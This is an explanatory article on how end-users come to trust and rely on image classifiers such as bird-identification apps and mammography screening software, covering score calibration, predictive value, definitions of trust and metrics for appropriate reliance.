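# End-User Trust in Deployed Image-Recognition Systems and How the Setting of Use Shapes It

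## What an image classifier tells its user

Image-recognition software names what is in a picture. Birdwatchers use it to identify birds they have photographed, foragers to identify mushrooms, and radiologists to find mammograms that may need a second look. Researchers who study end-user trust examine when people act on the software's answer, when they set it aside, and whether they choose well. They draw on psychology, human-computer interaction and medicine because these decisions depend on the person and the circumstances as well as the software.

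An *image classifier* is software that takes an image and returns one or more labels, usually with a score for each. The *end-user* is the person who receives that output and acts on it. The *setting of use* is everything else that affects the decision, such as how hard the task is, the consequences of a mistake and who is responsible for it.

Species apps are probably the most familiar classifiers. Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, names birds from photos or sound recordings. Its photo feature covers more than 6,900 species, according to a help page from eBird, the Lab's database of bird sightings. According to Merlin's *Birding reaches new highs on Global Big Day 2026* (2026), 2.1 million of its users joined a single day of birdwatching that May. iNaturalist, a website and app, covers plants, fungi and animals. People post photos of wild organisms there, and other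 members confirm or correct the names. Medical classifiers score scans for signs of disease. General chatbots also accept photos of things like a rash or a berry. A chatbot used this way does a classifier's job, but it normally replies in prose and gives no score.

The people involved also differ. Hobbyists use a classifier for pleasure, but they are not necessarily novices. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, chose Merlin for a study of trust partly because its users' knowledge of birds varies widely. A professional uses a classifier at work, and an overseer is responsible for what others decide with it. Often the image is also about a person. German breast screening involves all of these people except the hobbyist. The result affects the woman whose mammograms are read. Two radiologists read them, and if either finds them suspicious, both discuss the case with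 a head radiologist.

### From a photo to a ranked list

To a computer, a photo is a grid of numbers recording the brightness of each colour at each point. Developers show a neural network a great many labelled photos and adjust its internal numbers until its output matches the labels. For a new photo, the network then computes one raw number $z_k$ for every label $k$ it knows. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these into positive scores that add up to one:

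$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The app sorts the labels by score and displays the top few.

Each score is therefore a share of a fixed total, which the formula divides only among the labels on the list. If a bird classifier of this plain design is given a photo of a teapot, it still assigns the whole total to birds. The same happens with rare species. iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026) reports that the model covers 112,613 taxa (mostly species, with some broader groups) and that a taxon joins the list once it has around 100 photos. A beetle species with only 40 photos has no label of its own, so the model can at best name its genus or family.

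Many species look alike, so apps also use the place and date of the photo. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, worked out a simple way to do it. One model scores the species $y$ from the image $I$, a second scores it from the place and time $x$, and the system multiplies the two:

$$P(y \mid I, x) \propto P(y \mid I)\,P(y \mid x)$$

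Their example is the European toad and the spiny toad, which are hard to tell apart by eye but live in different parts of Europe. Suppose the image model gives the European toad 0.55 and the spiny toad 0.45, while the location model gives them 0.1 and 0.6. Multiplying the scores gives 0.055 and 0.27, which rescale to 17% and 83%, so the spiny toad now ranks first. This method assumes that, for a given species, the picture holds no further information about the place. That is not quite true, because backgrounds can reveal the place, but the method works well enough. On a collection of 8,142 species, adding place and date raised the share of correct first guesses from 60.2% to 72.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from place, since the share was still 72.4% without the date. In *RANGE* (2025), newer location models also raised accuracy on those species.

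iNaturalist described its own version in *Introducing the iNaturalist Geomodel* (2023). Weighting by location lifted correct first suggestions from 75% to 87%. By default the site then shows only species that the model expects nearby, and in about six cases out of 100 this filter removes the right answer. Those cases may well include the finds an enthusiast cares about most. When a dragonfly expert checked the 223 records that the location model ranked as most out of place, 197 were misidentifications, but the rest included genuine extensions of a species' known range. Merlin lets the user switch the filter off by answering "I Don't Know" when the app asks for place and date.

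### From a score to a flag

A medical image classifier often only has to tell its user whether a scan is suspicious. It flags the scan if the score reaches a chosen *threshold* and otherwise does nothing. Some systems use two thresholds. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in the German programme, where radiologists could choose to work with a commercial classifier. The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had already read the images as clear. The remaining examinations, about two in five, carried no mark.

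Two quantities describe how well a classifier's flags separate positive images, which contain the target, from negative images, which do not. *Sensitivity* is the share of positive images that the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of negative images that it does not flag. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The threshold therefore sets the balance between missed targets and false alarms, and the end-user has rarely chosen it.

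*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (2021) tested a classifier on breast lesions for which radiologists had already recalled women for more tests. At the cutoff that lost the least sensitivity, the share of recalls that turned out to be cancer rose from 12.8% to 16.5%, but the classifier dismissed 17 of the 295 malignant lesions that the radiologists had caught.

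### What a flag is worth

Neither sensitivity nor specificity answers the question of someone looking at a flag, which is how likely it is to be right. That probability is the *positive predictive value*. It depends on a third quantity, *prevalence*, the share of images that really contain the thing in question. In symbols:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

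Counts are easier to work with. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is given two sets of 10,000 images, one from a collection where half are positive and one from a collection where 0.6% are.

| | Half are positive | 0.6% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive images | 5,000 | 60 |
| Right flags (90% of positives) | 4,500 | 54 |
| Negative images | 5,000 | 9,940 |
| Wrong flags (5% of negatives) | 250 | 497 |
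| All flags | 4,750 | 551 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 10% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. In the second, there are so many more negatives than positives that wrongly flagging 5% of the negatives produces far more false flags than the 54 correct ones. An unflagged image in that column is almost certainly negative, however, since only 6 of the 9,449 unflagged images are positive.

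The second column is close to real screening. Eisemann and colleagues report 6.2 cancers for every 1,000 women. Radiologists in their study saw 2,233 alerts, and 204 of these led to a cancer diagnosis, or 9%. The match with the table is partly luck, because the alerts appeared only on images that a radiologist had just judged clear, so the obvious cancers were already out of the pool. But a radiologist who used the system would have found, correctly, that most of its alerts came to nothing. (Rarity also changes how people search and respond, which is a separate effect from this arithmetic.)

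Even trained people get this wrong. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% answered incorrectly, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that weighted answers by confidence. The sample was small, and the marking of the open questions allowed only rounding errors. The problems also used percentages, which people find harder than counts like those in the table. Still, the usual mistakes are old and well documented. People mistake sensitivity for predictive value ("it catches 90% of cancers, so a flag means a 90% chance of cancer"), or they ignore prevalence.

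A species app that weights its scores by location has already partly adjusted for local prevalence, because its location model in effect estimates how common each species is in the area. A user who sees only a flag has to make that adjustment alone.

### Scores as probabilities

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that 80% of all outputs with that score are correct, and likewise for every other score. One can check this by collecting many outputs with scores near 0.8 and counting how many are correct. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee calibration, since it only makes the scores add up to one. To improve calibration, developers can rescale the scores afterwards using images they kept out of training.

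Calibration is different from accuracy. A classifier that gave every mammogram in the German programme a score of 0.0062 would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Conversely, a classifier can rank images very well even if all its scores are too high.

Calibration also depends on the population in which a classifier is used. Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated on the collection where half the images are positive, so that it raises the odds from even to nine to one. In the collection where 0.6% are positive, the starting odds are about 1 to 166, so the same image with the same score has odds of 9 to 166, or roughly a 5% chance of being positive. If a hospital buys a classifier tuned on a collection rich in cancers and reads its uncorrected scores as probabilities in routine screening, it will greatly overestimate the chance of cancer.

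### Photos unlike the training data

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that new images resemble the ones developers used to train and test the classifier. When they do not, which is called *distribution shift*, accuracy usually falls. The network has learned whatever patterns separated the labels in its training photos, and in other photos those patterns may be missing or may go with a different label. A new camera or an unfamiliar region, season or angle can be enough to cause this.

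Geography is the clearest case in species apps, whose users are spread unevenly across the world. iNaturalist reported that accuracy outside North America had improved noticeably with one earlier model, and suspected that this was largely because the training data had nearly doubled. The location model has the same weakness. In 2023 a user noticed that it predicted two South American owls would occur in Antarctica. A staff member replied that the model probably could not yet handle Antarctica because it had so little data from there.

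A shift in the kind of images a classifier receives is hard for the end-user to notice because the output looks the same as before. The scores still add up to one, and the top score may still be high. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021) describes sensitivity and specificity as "generally considered stable for a given test", but for an image classifier that holds only while the images stay of the same kind. The German screening study is valuable partly because it covered 12 sites and mammography machines from five manufacturers.

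### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Companies and projects tend to advertise only the share of test images that their classifier labelled correctly. This figure can be nearly meaningless for rare targets. In the collection where 0.6% of images contain the target, the classifier from the table is right on 95% of images, while a program that never flags anything is right on 99.4%.

The choice of test photos also affects reported accuracy. iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* (2024) gives an average accuracy of 90.7% on photos not used in training. They came from "Research Grade" observations, whose identification the community has agreed on. This provides reliable answers to test against, but presumably favours photos clear enough for people to agree about. Accuracy is therefore likely to be lower when a photo is blurred or the subject is partly hidden.

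An average over single attempts also hides inconsistency, which matters most for chatbots because they can answer the same question differently the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. More than half were about an image, for example how many mugs have no steam rising from them or which way an arrow points. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then counted a group as solved only if the model answered all four variants correctly on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers. The same five models solved 86% of the groups on average, and the best solved 92%.

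Some drop is inevitable, because one mistake in sixteen tries fails the group. The best model was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes were random, it would have passed only about 70% of groups, but it passed 92%, so its mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right only on some tries. Asking again can expose the second kind of error, but with the first kind the user just gets another wrong answer.

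These percentages do not apply to everyday photos, because every question had made at least one model fail while the researchers were writing the test. The types of error probably do. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. The wording of the wrong answers gave users little warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct answers in the same way, so these figures cannot show whether a chatbot's answer is more likely to be wrong when it hedges.

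## Trust, and what it is not

Whether people act on a classifier's answers depends on whether they trust it as well as on how often it is right. Researchers have used the word "trust" for a belief, a feeling, an intention and an action, which makes their studies hard to compare. According to Kim and colleagues, many papers on trust in AI don't define it, and most of the others use one of two definitions.

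In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust between people who work together as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster is willing because they expect the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) extended the idea to machines such as autopilots. They called trust "the attitude that an agent", which can be a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation where the individual is uncertain and vulnerable.

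Both definitions contain the same three elements. The first is *vulnerability*, meaning that the outcome is uncertain and could be bad for the truster. The second is *positive expectation*, meaning that the truster thinks a bad outcome unlikely. The third is that trust is an *attitude*, a way of thinking and feeling that often shows in behaviour but is not itself behaviour. People outside the research literature seem to understand the word in much the same way. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who develop AI for risky decisions and seven people affected by such decisions. The interviewees also spoke of vulnerability and positive expectations, and added that the task must be complex. The sample was small, and the researchers found part of it through colleagues and friends.

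The definitions differ over "willingness". Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. They treat trust as an attitude and Mayer's willingness as an intention, because intentions and behaviour also respond to workload, time pressure and self-confidence. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

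### Terms close to trust

Suppose a forager uses an app to identify mushrooms. Each term in the table describes something different about her.

| Term | Meaning | The forager |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Willingness to be vulnerable to a system because one expects it to do well | She is prepared to eat what the app calls edible |
| Perceived trustworthiness | A judgement of the system's ability, integrity and benevolence | She thinks the app is good at mushrooms and its makers are honest |
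| Confidence | A positive expectation with nothing at risk | She expects the app to name a mushroom in a magazine photo |
| Distrust | Refusal to be vulnerable because one expects the system may fail | She will not eat anything on its word |
| Reliance | Acting on the output, whatever one's attitude | She eats the mushroom |
| Compliance | Doing what the system advises, for whatever reason | She throws a mushroom away because the app shows a warning |

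Distrust is more than a lack of trust, since someone who has just installed the app may neither trust nor distrust it. Compliance is a form of reliance in this table, but research on alarms often separates the two. In that research, operators comply when they respond to an alarm and rely when they do nothing because the alarm is silent. With a mammogram classifier, a radiologist would comply by recalling a woman because of a flag and rely by clearing her because there was none.

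Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from predictability. A manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody will trust that manager with bad news. Similarly, a birder who knows that an app always gets young gulls wrong can predict its errors, but she has no reason to trust it on those birds.

### From perceived trustworthiness to risk

Mayer's model describes how trust forms and changes. It begins with the truster's *propensity to trust*, a stable trait that matters most before there is any information about the other party. As information arrives, the truster judges three qualities:

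- *Ability* is skill in a particular domain. A colleague who is excellent at analysis may be bad with customers.
- *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at any cost is consistent, but lacks integrity in this sense unless the truster accepts that principle.
- *Benevolence* is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it.

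The three can vary separately. A mentor may be skilled and honest but care little about a particular junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake.

These judgements and the propensity together produce trust, which involves no risk until the truster acts on it. In the model, trusters take the risk if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive in the situation, which they judge without considering the other party's qualities. Our forager might therefore use the app to label photos but refuse to use it to decide what to eat, although her opinion of it is the same in both cases. The outcome then affects her judgements of ability, integrity and benevolence, and so her trust the next time.

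Trust and risk have no common unit, so the comparison between them is more a metaphor than a calculation. Outcomes can also feed back into trust only if the truster learns of them. A forager who eats a poisonous mushroom will probably find out, but a birder who records the wrong warbler may never learn of the mistake, which then leaves her trust unchanged or even strengthens it.

Lee and See adapted the three qualities to machines. They replaced ability with *performance*, or what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity became *process*, or how the automation works and whether its method suits the situation. Benevolence became *purpose*, or why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. A radiologist judging a mammogram classifier could ask how it has done on scans from clinics like hers (performance), whether it responds to tissue or to marks left by a particular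 scanner (process), and whether its designers built it for screening healthy women or for examining women with symptoms (purpose).

Performance corresponds closely to ability. Process corresponds only loosely to integrity, and purpose to benevolence, because a machine has no principles or goodwill. Lee and See acknowledge this, but they respond that automation embodies its designers' intentions and that people often attribute intentions to it anyway. However, Mayer's definition of benevolence excludes the profit motive, and companies sell many medical classifiers for profit. Knowing what such a product is for does not show that anyone behind it cares about the user.

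Trust in machines can also develop in a different order from trust between people, which often starts with observed behaviour and only later becomes faith in the other's motives. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators developed faith early, having read what the automation was for before they saw it perform. Someone who downloads an app because of its description is in a similar position. Lee and See also report that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, which suggests that a few early mistakes could badly damage it.

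Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Calibration here describes the user's attitude, not the classifier's scores. They add that trust should be *specific*. For example, a birder would trust an app more on ducks than on gulls, and less in a region where it has had little training data.

### Trust as belief in a contract

Trust could still match capability by luck, so Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, asked what causes the trust. They use the word *contract* for the particular thing a person trusts a system to do, whether explicit or implied. For example, a system might have one contract to name common garden birds correctly and another to keep the user's location private. A system is *trustworthy* to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person *trusts* the system to keep the contract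 if she perceives it as trustworthy and accepts vulnerability to what it does, which requires that she perceive some risk.

Even trust that a model is correct can be limited to certain types of case. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, no better than chance. A user then learns from an explanation that the model is more likely to be right on some types of case than on others. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but she can now trust it on the cases where it does well because she can tell them from the others.

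Trust is *warranted*, on this account, only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the person's trust would change if the system's capability, and nothing else, changed. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of an attractive interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the two often occur together. But a user whose trust comes from the interface would trust the model just as much if it became much less accurate, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. An experimenter can run a version of this test by measuring trust before and after making the model better or worse.

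Trust can therefore be *calibrated* without being *warranted*. A user who trusts an excellent model because she likes its interface has the right level of trust for the wrong reason. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) accepts that appropriate trust need not be warranted, though warranted trust should mostly be appropriate. The reason for trust matters when something changes. For example, if an update makes the model worse, liking the interface won't alert her to the decline.

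Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two routes to warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from understanding how the system reasons and finding that it reasons as it should. *Extrinsic* trust comes from evidence of its behaviour, such as its record in use, its results on test images or an expert's opinion of it. Someone who knows little about birds does not know how a good identification should proceed, so even a clear account of the system's reasoning cannot give her intrinsic trust. She can still have extrinsic trust, but because of distribution shift, a good record supports that trust only for images similar to those in the record. *Trust in AI* (2022) goes further and argues that understanding a model's workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. It recasts contract-based trust as a person's own estimate of the probability that the model will fulfil the contract, given what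 she knows of its behaviour. How much to let the model decide is a separate question, which also depends on the consequences of failure.

Jacovi and colleagues are less clear about reputation. They treat trust in a system's developers as trust between people, and say that warrant is ill-defined for such trust. Yet they count an expert's opinion of the system as a source of extrinsic trust. A birder who trusts Merlin because ornithologists at Cornell made it falls somewhere between these two cases. If the app were poor, those ornithologists would presumably have noticed and not released it, so its quality affects her trust, though only through their judgement.

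### Four hard cases

A website pays someone a flat fee to label bird photos with an AI's help, and she then rates her trust in the AI at six out of seven. She loses nothing if she makes mistakes, so by Kim and colleagues' definitions her rating measures confidence rather than trust. If she already knew all the birds, Jacovi and colleagues would object that she did not depend on the AI. They recommend studying trust in tasks that take real effort and where errors do harm. A bonus for correct answers would make her slightly vulnerable, but nobody has established how much vulnerability trust requires. Kim and colleagues counted a birder's disappointment at a wrong name as a negative consequence, so by their standard a paid participant who takes pride in her work is vulnerable too. It seems better to treat vulnerability as a matter of degree, and to be wary of applying results from participants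 with little to lose to users who have a lot to lose.

A hospital might require a radiologist to use a tool she doubts. On borderline scans she follows its flags because overriding one means extra paperwork. A log of her decisions would show heavy reliance, but she expects the tool to do badly and did not choose to depend on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust, and Mayer and colleagues say the same of coworkers who cooperate because they have no alternative. A researcher therefore could not infer from the log whether she trusts the tool. If the hospital only required her to open the tool and she ignored its output, she would not be relying on it.

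A person can also trust an app but reject one of its answers. A birder who trusts an app and uses it every weekend still rejects its answer when it suggests a species that has never occurred in his county. Kim and colleagues found this pattern among Merlin's users. Trust doesn't require believing every output. He trusts the app because of what it usually does, but he knows something that counts against its answer for this photo. The contract he has in mind is probably that the app "gets common birds right", and one odd suggestion does not break it. But if he independently checked every answer before using it, it would be hard to call his attitude trust. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking a risk on the other party.

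The fourth person gives a poor mushroom app five stars. If she would eat what it recommends, she trusts it, since trust requires only that she *perceive* the app as trustworthy. Whether her trust is warranted depends on why she trusts the app. If it is because she likes the design, her trust is unwarranted. If it is because she has photographed only two common species, which the app does recognise, and has noticed that it gets them right, her trust is warranted for those two but becomes dangerous when she uses the app on a third. Her rating doesn't show which reason applies. It may not even reflect trust, because she could think highly of the app's ability and still not risk her health on it.

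### Can anyone trust a classifier?

So far, the discussion has assumed that a person can trust a piece of software. Mayer and colleagues did not assume this. Their definition covers only parties whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition". A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, they wrote, but does not trust the weather. Some philosophers would say the same about classifiers, and their argument runs as follows:

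1. Trust differs from mere reliance in that it can be betrayed.
2. Only an agent capable of commitments can betray anyone.
3. A classifier has no commitments.
4. So people can rely on a classifier, but they cannot trust it.

The idea about betrayal comes from the philosopher Annette Baier (1986). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, a person who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but it has not betrayed her. Baier thought that people feel betrayed when someone turns out to lack the goodwill they had counted on. Critics replied that patients can trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting goodwill. Katherine Hawley (2014) instead proposed that trusting someone to do something means believing they have committed to it and relying on them to follow through.

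Mark Ryan applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020). Some theories of trust require the trusted party to have emotions, and others require it to be able to bear responsibility. Ryan argues that AI meets neither condition. It does satisfy theories that treat trust as just a rational bet on someone's behaviour, but in Ryan's view those theories describe reliance rather than trust. Joshua Hatherley reached a similar conclusion about medicine in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), arguing that a diagnostic system can be reliable without being trustworthy. Hatherley fears that trust between patients and clinicians will suffer if patients have to depend on such systems.

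Each premise has critics. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, in the hope that being trusted will make the child more responsible. If the child lets them down, they are likely to feel disappointed rather than betrayed, yet many people would still call this trust. In *Trust Does Not Need to Be Human* (2021), a direct reply to Hatherley, Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò say that a doctor trusts a medical AI when she relies on it with little monitoring or control. This definition separates trust from mere reliance without mentioning betrayal, and it doesn't require the system to have any uniquely human quality. But it leaves out much of what worried Hatherley, because a doctor who has stopped checking the system may simply be careless.

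In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that agents are not the only things that can betray us. When climbers talk of trusting a rope, or earthquake survivors say they no longer trust the ground, Nguyen takes them literally. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it and stop asking whether it will hold. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it at every step, so she does not trust it. She does trust a pavement, and if it gives way she feels something sharper than disappointment, which Nguyen compares to being betrayed by one's own memory or shaking hands. People build the things they trust into their own thinking and acting, so when one of those things fails, they feel that part of themselves has failed.

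Nguyen reports that philosophers who work on trust find "betrayed by the ground" a bizarre phrase, and they could reply that it is a figure of speech. Nguyen claims only that trust has two forms, one for agents and another, the unquestioning attitude, that extends to objects, and does not claim that ropes deserve moral blame. The older argument may therefore still be right about the first form, which involves commitments. But the unquestioning attitude fits classifiers well. A birder who copies the app's answer straight into her records has this attitude. Trust of this kind can be a poor goal for a hospital, because a radiologist cannot hold an unquestioning attitude toward a tool and also question each of its flags.

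One can accept that a classifier has no commitments and look for commitments in the people behind it. Sanford Goldberg, whom Nguyen discusses, suggests that when a phone fails, its owner's sense of betrayal is really aimed at the manufacturer. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. Vereschak and colleagues' interviews fit this view, since trust in AI seemed to depend more on other people than on features of the system.

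Nguyen replies that the makers of machine-learning systems often do not understand what they have built, so their good intentions guarantee little. Nguyen also argues that trusting a maker does not settle whether to trust a particular object. Even a climber who admires a rope's manufacturer wants to know what has happened to her own old rope. Similarly, a hospital that has just bought new scanners may be certain that the classifier's developer is honest and still not know whether the classifier works on images from those scanners.

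Much of this dispute arises because the two sides ask different questions. Psychologists study the attitudes people form towards a classifier and how these affect their behaviour, which they can do even if the attitudes are misplaced. Ryan and Hatherley ask whether the attitudes are fitting. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. If a classifier misses a cancer, the patient may well feel betrayed, but only the people who built it, bought it or read her scan can be held responsible for the mistake.

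## When reliance is appropriate, and how to measure it

Users can make two kinds of mistake when they decide whether to accept an output. *Over-reliance* is accepting an output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting one that is right. A birder over-relies if she records a chiffchaff as a willow warbler because the app misidentified it. She under-relies if she keeps her own wrong name for a gull that the app identified correctly.

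*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. It is one cause of over-reliance, and researchers have looked for it among radiologists reading mammograms. But people also accept wrong outputs without this bias. For example, a beginner who can't identify a bird and accepts an app's wrong answer has no contrary evidence to discount.

*Appropriate reliance* means telling a system's correct outputs from its incorrect ones and acting on that judgement. A radiologist who recognises a false alarm but still recalls the woman for further tests has made the right judgement but not acted on it.

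### Why matching trust to accuracy is not enough

Even if trust should match what a classifier can do, accepting 90% of the answers from a classifier that is right 90% of the time can be worse than accepting all of them. Suppose it labels 100 scans as normal or suspicious, and a user rejects ten of its answers at random. On average nine of those ten were right, so she introduces nine mistakes and corrects one. Her accuracy is 82%, compared with 90% if she had accepted every answer.

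Another user might reject the ten wrong answers and reach 100%, and a third might reject ten right answers and reach only 80%. All three accept 90% of the outputs. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They add that accuracy alone can also mislead, because a new feature may raise it just by making people follow the AI more often.

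Users can judge which answers to accept only if the system's errors have some pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which they cannot. If all of an app's errors were random, a birder would do best to accept every answer when the app was more accurate than she was, and none when it was less accurate.

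### Comparing answers before and after advice

The traditional way to measure over-reliance is to count how often people's final answers repeat the AI's mistakes. The trouble is that they might have made the same mistakes alone. Schemmer and colleagues borrowed a procedure from research on human advice to deal with this. Each participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. The researchers then calculate two ratios, *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR):

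$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the user switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the user keeps her right answer}}{\text{cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

Suppose a user and an AI label 100 images. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong label and she keeps it.

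| At first | Images | What the user does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 61 | Keeps her answer | 61 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | Switches in 18 | 18 |
| Only the user right | 9 | Holds firm in 3 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 6 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 82 |

Her RAIR is 18/24, or 0.75, and her RSR is 3/9, or 0.33. Alone, she would have scored 70 and the AI 85. Together they score 82.

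The pair can beat the AI only if the user rescues more images than she spoils. If $N_U$ is the number of images that only the user got right at first and $N_{AI}$ the number that only the AI got right, Schemmer and colleagues write this condition as

$$\text{RSR} \times N_U > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times N_{AI}$$

Here she gets 3 images right by keeping her own answer when the AI is wrong, and gets 6 wrong by rejecting the AI's correct answer, so the pair scores three below the AI alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how some researchers skip the ratios and ask only whether people do better with the AI than without it. By that standard the pairing is a success, since she gets 12 more images right than she would alone, though she would have gained 15 by accepting all of the AI's answers.

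The two ratios need to be read together. Someone who switched at random in a share $s$ of disagreements would have, on average, an RAIR of $s$ and an RSR of $1 - s$, which add up to one. Only a sum above one suggests that a user can tell right answers from wrong ones. The sum for the user in the example is 1.08. She switched in 75% of the cases where only the AI was right and in 67% of those where only she was right, so she could barely tell the two kinds of case apart.

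The same check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. In it, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that was right on exactly half of them. Participants who saw the AI's answers without explanations had an RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72, which add up to only 1.02. They switched about 30% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. This looks more like a habit of sticking with first answers than an ability to recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the high RSR.

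### Limits of the two ratios

Both ratios leave out the images on which the user and the AI agreed from the start. In the example, the user's final answer repeats 12 of the AI's 15 mistakes, but she changed her mind to match the AI in only six of those cases. Leaving out the other six avoids blaming the AI for mistakes she had already made, but it may also hide some harm. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan might look again if she were alone, but stop looking once the software agrees with her. When the target is rare, neither the user nor the AI finds anything in most cases, so the ratios leave most cases out.

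With thousands of possible labels, the user and the AI can also give different wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out as well. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, instead counted a switch from one wrong multiple-choice answer to another as over-reliance, partly because people learn more by working on the question themselves. Neither rule suits species apps very well, because a birder who moves from the wrong family to the wrong species in the right genus has improved her record.

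Small samples are a more common problem. The RSR in the example is calculated from nine images, and a 95% confidence interval for three out of nine runs from about 7% to 70%. If a user is never right when the AI is wrong, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour being measured. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to switch, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered the RAIR in their experiment. Most people who photograph a bird and open an app have not written down a guess. Asking for a first answer is closer to the procedure in the German screening programme, where alerts appeared only after a radiologist had read the images as clear.

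Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, used the two ratios in a bird-identification experiment with 274 people. They also describe an alternative by Cabitza and colleagues, who measure automation bias as an odds ratio. It compares the odds that the AI talks a user out of a right answer with the odds that she resists. For the 100 images it is

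$$\frac{6/94}{3/97} \approx 2.1$$

A value above one means that the user followed wrong advice more often than she rejected it. Despite its name, this number does not establish a bias in the sense defined above, because she may have weighed the evidence fairly and still been misled.

### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Raees and Papangelis conclude in their April 2026 review that people's stated trust in a system does not show whether they rely on it appropriately, although asking about trust is much easier than measuring behaviour. They searched for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and kept 22 studies from 729 records. Ten used the traditional measures, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, and two used Cabitza and colleagues' approach.

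They object to ratings because people may report high trust in a system that tends to agree with them, whether or not it is right. Two experiments support their conclusion. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's advice. The ratings therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in that frequency, which itself doesn't show whether people followed the advice when it was right. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR. The effects were small, but they suggest that raising trust, rather like moving a classifier's threshold, reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other without making users better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

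Counting agreement is not much better. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports an "agreement fraction", the share of final answers that match the AI's, and a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. For the 100 images, these are 91% and 73%. They would be the same if she had switched on a different 24 of the 33 images and got every one of them right.

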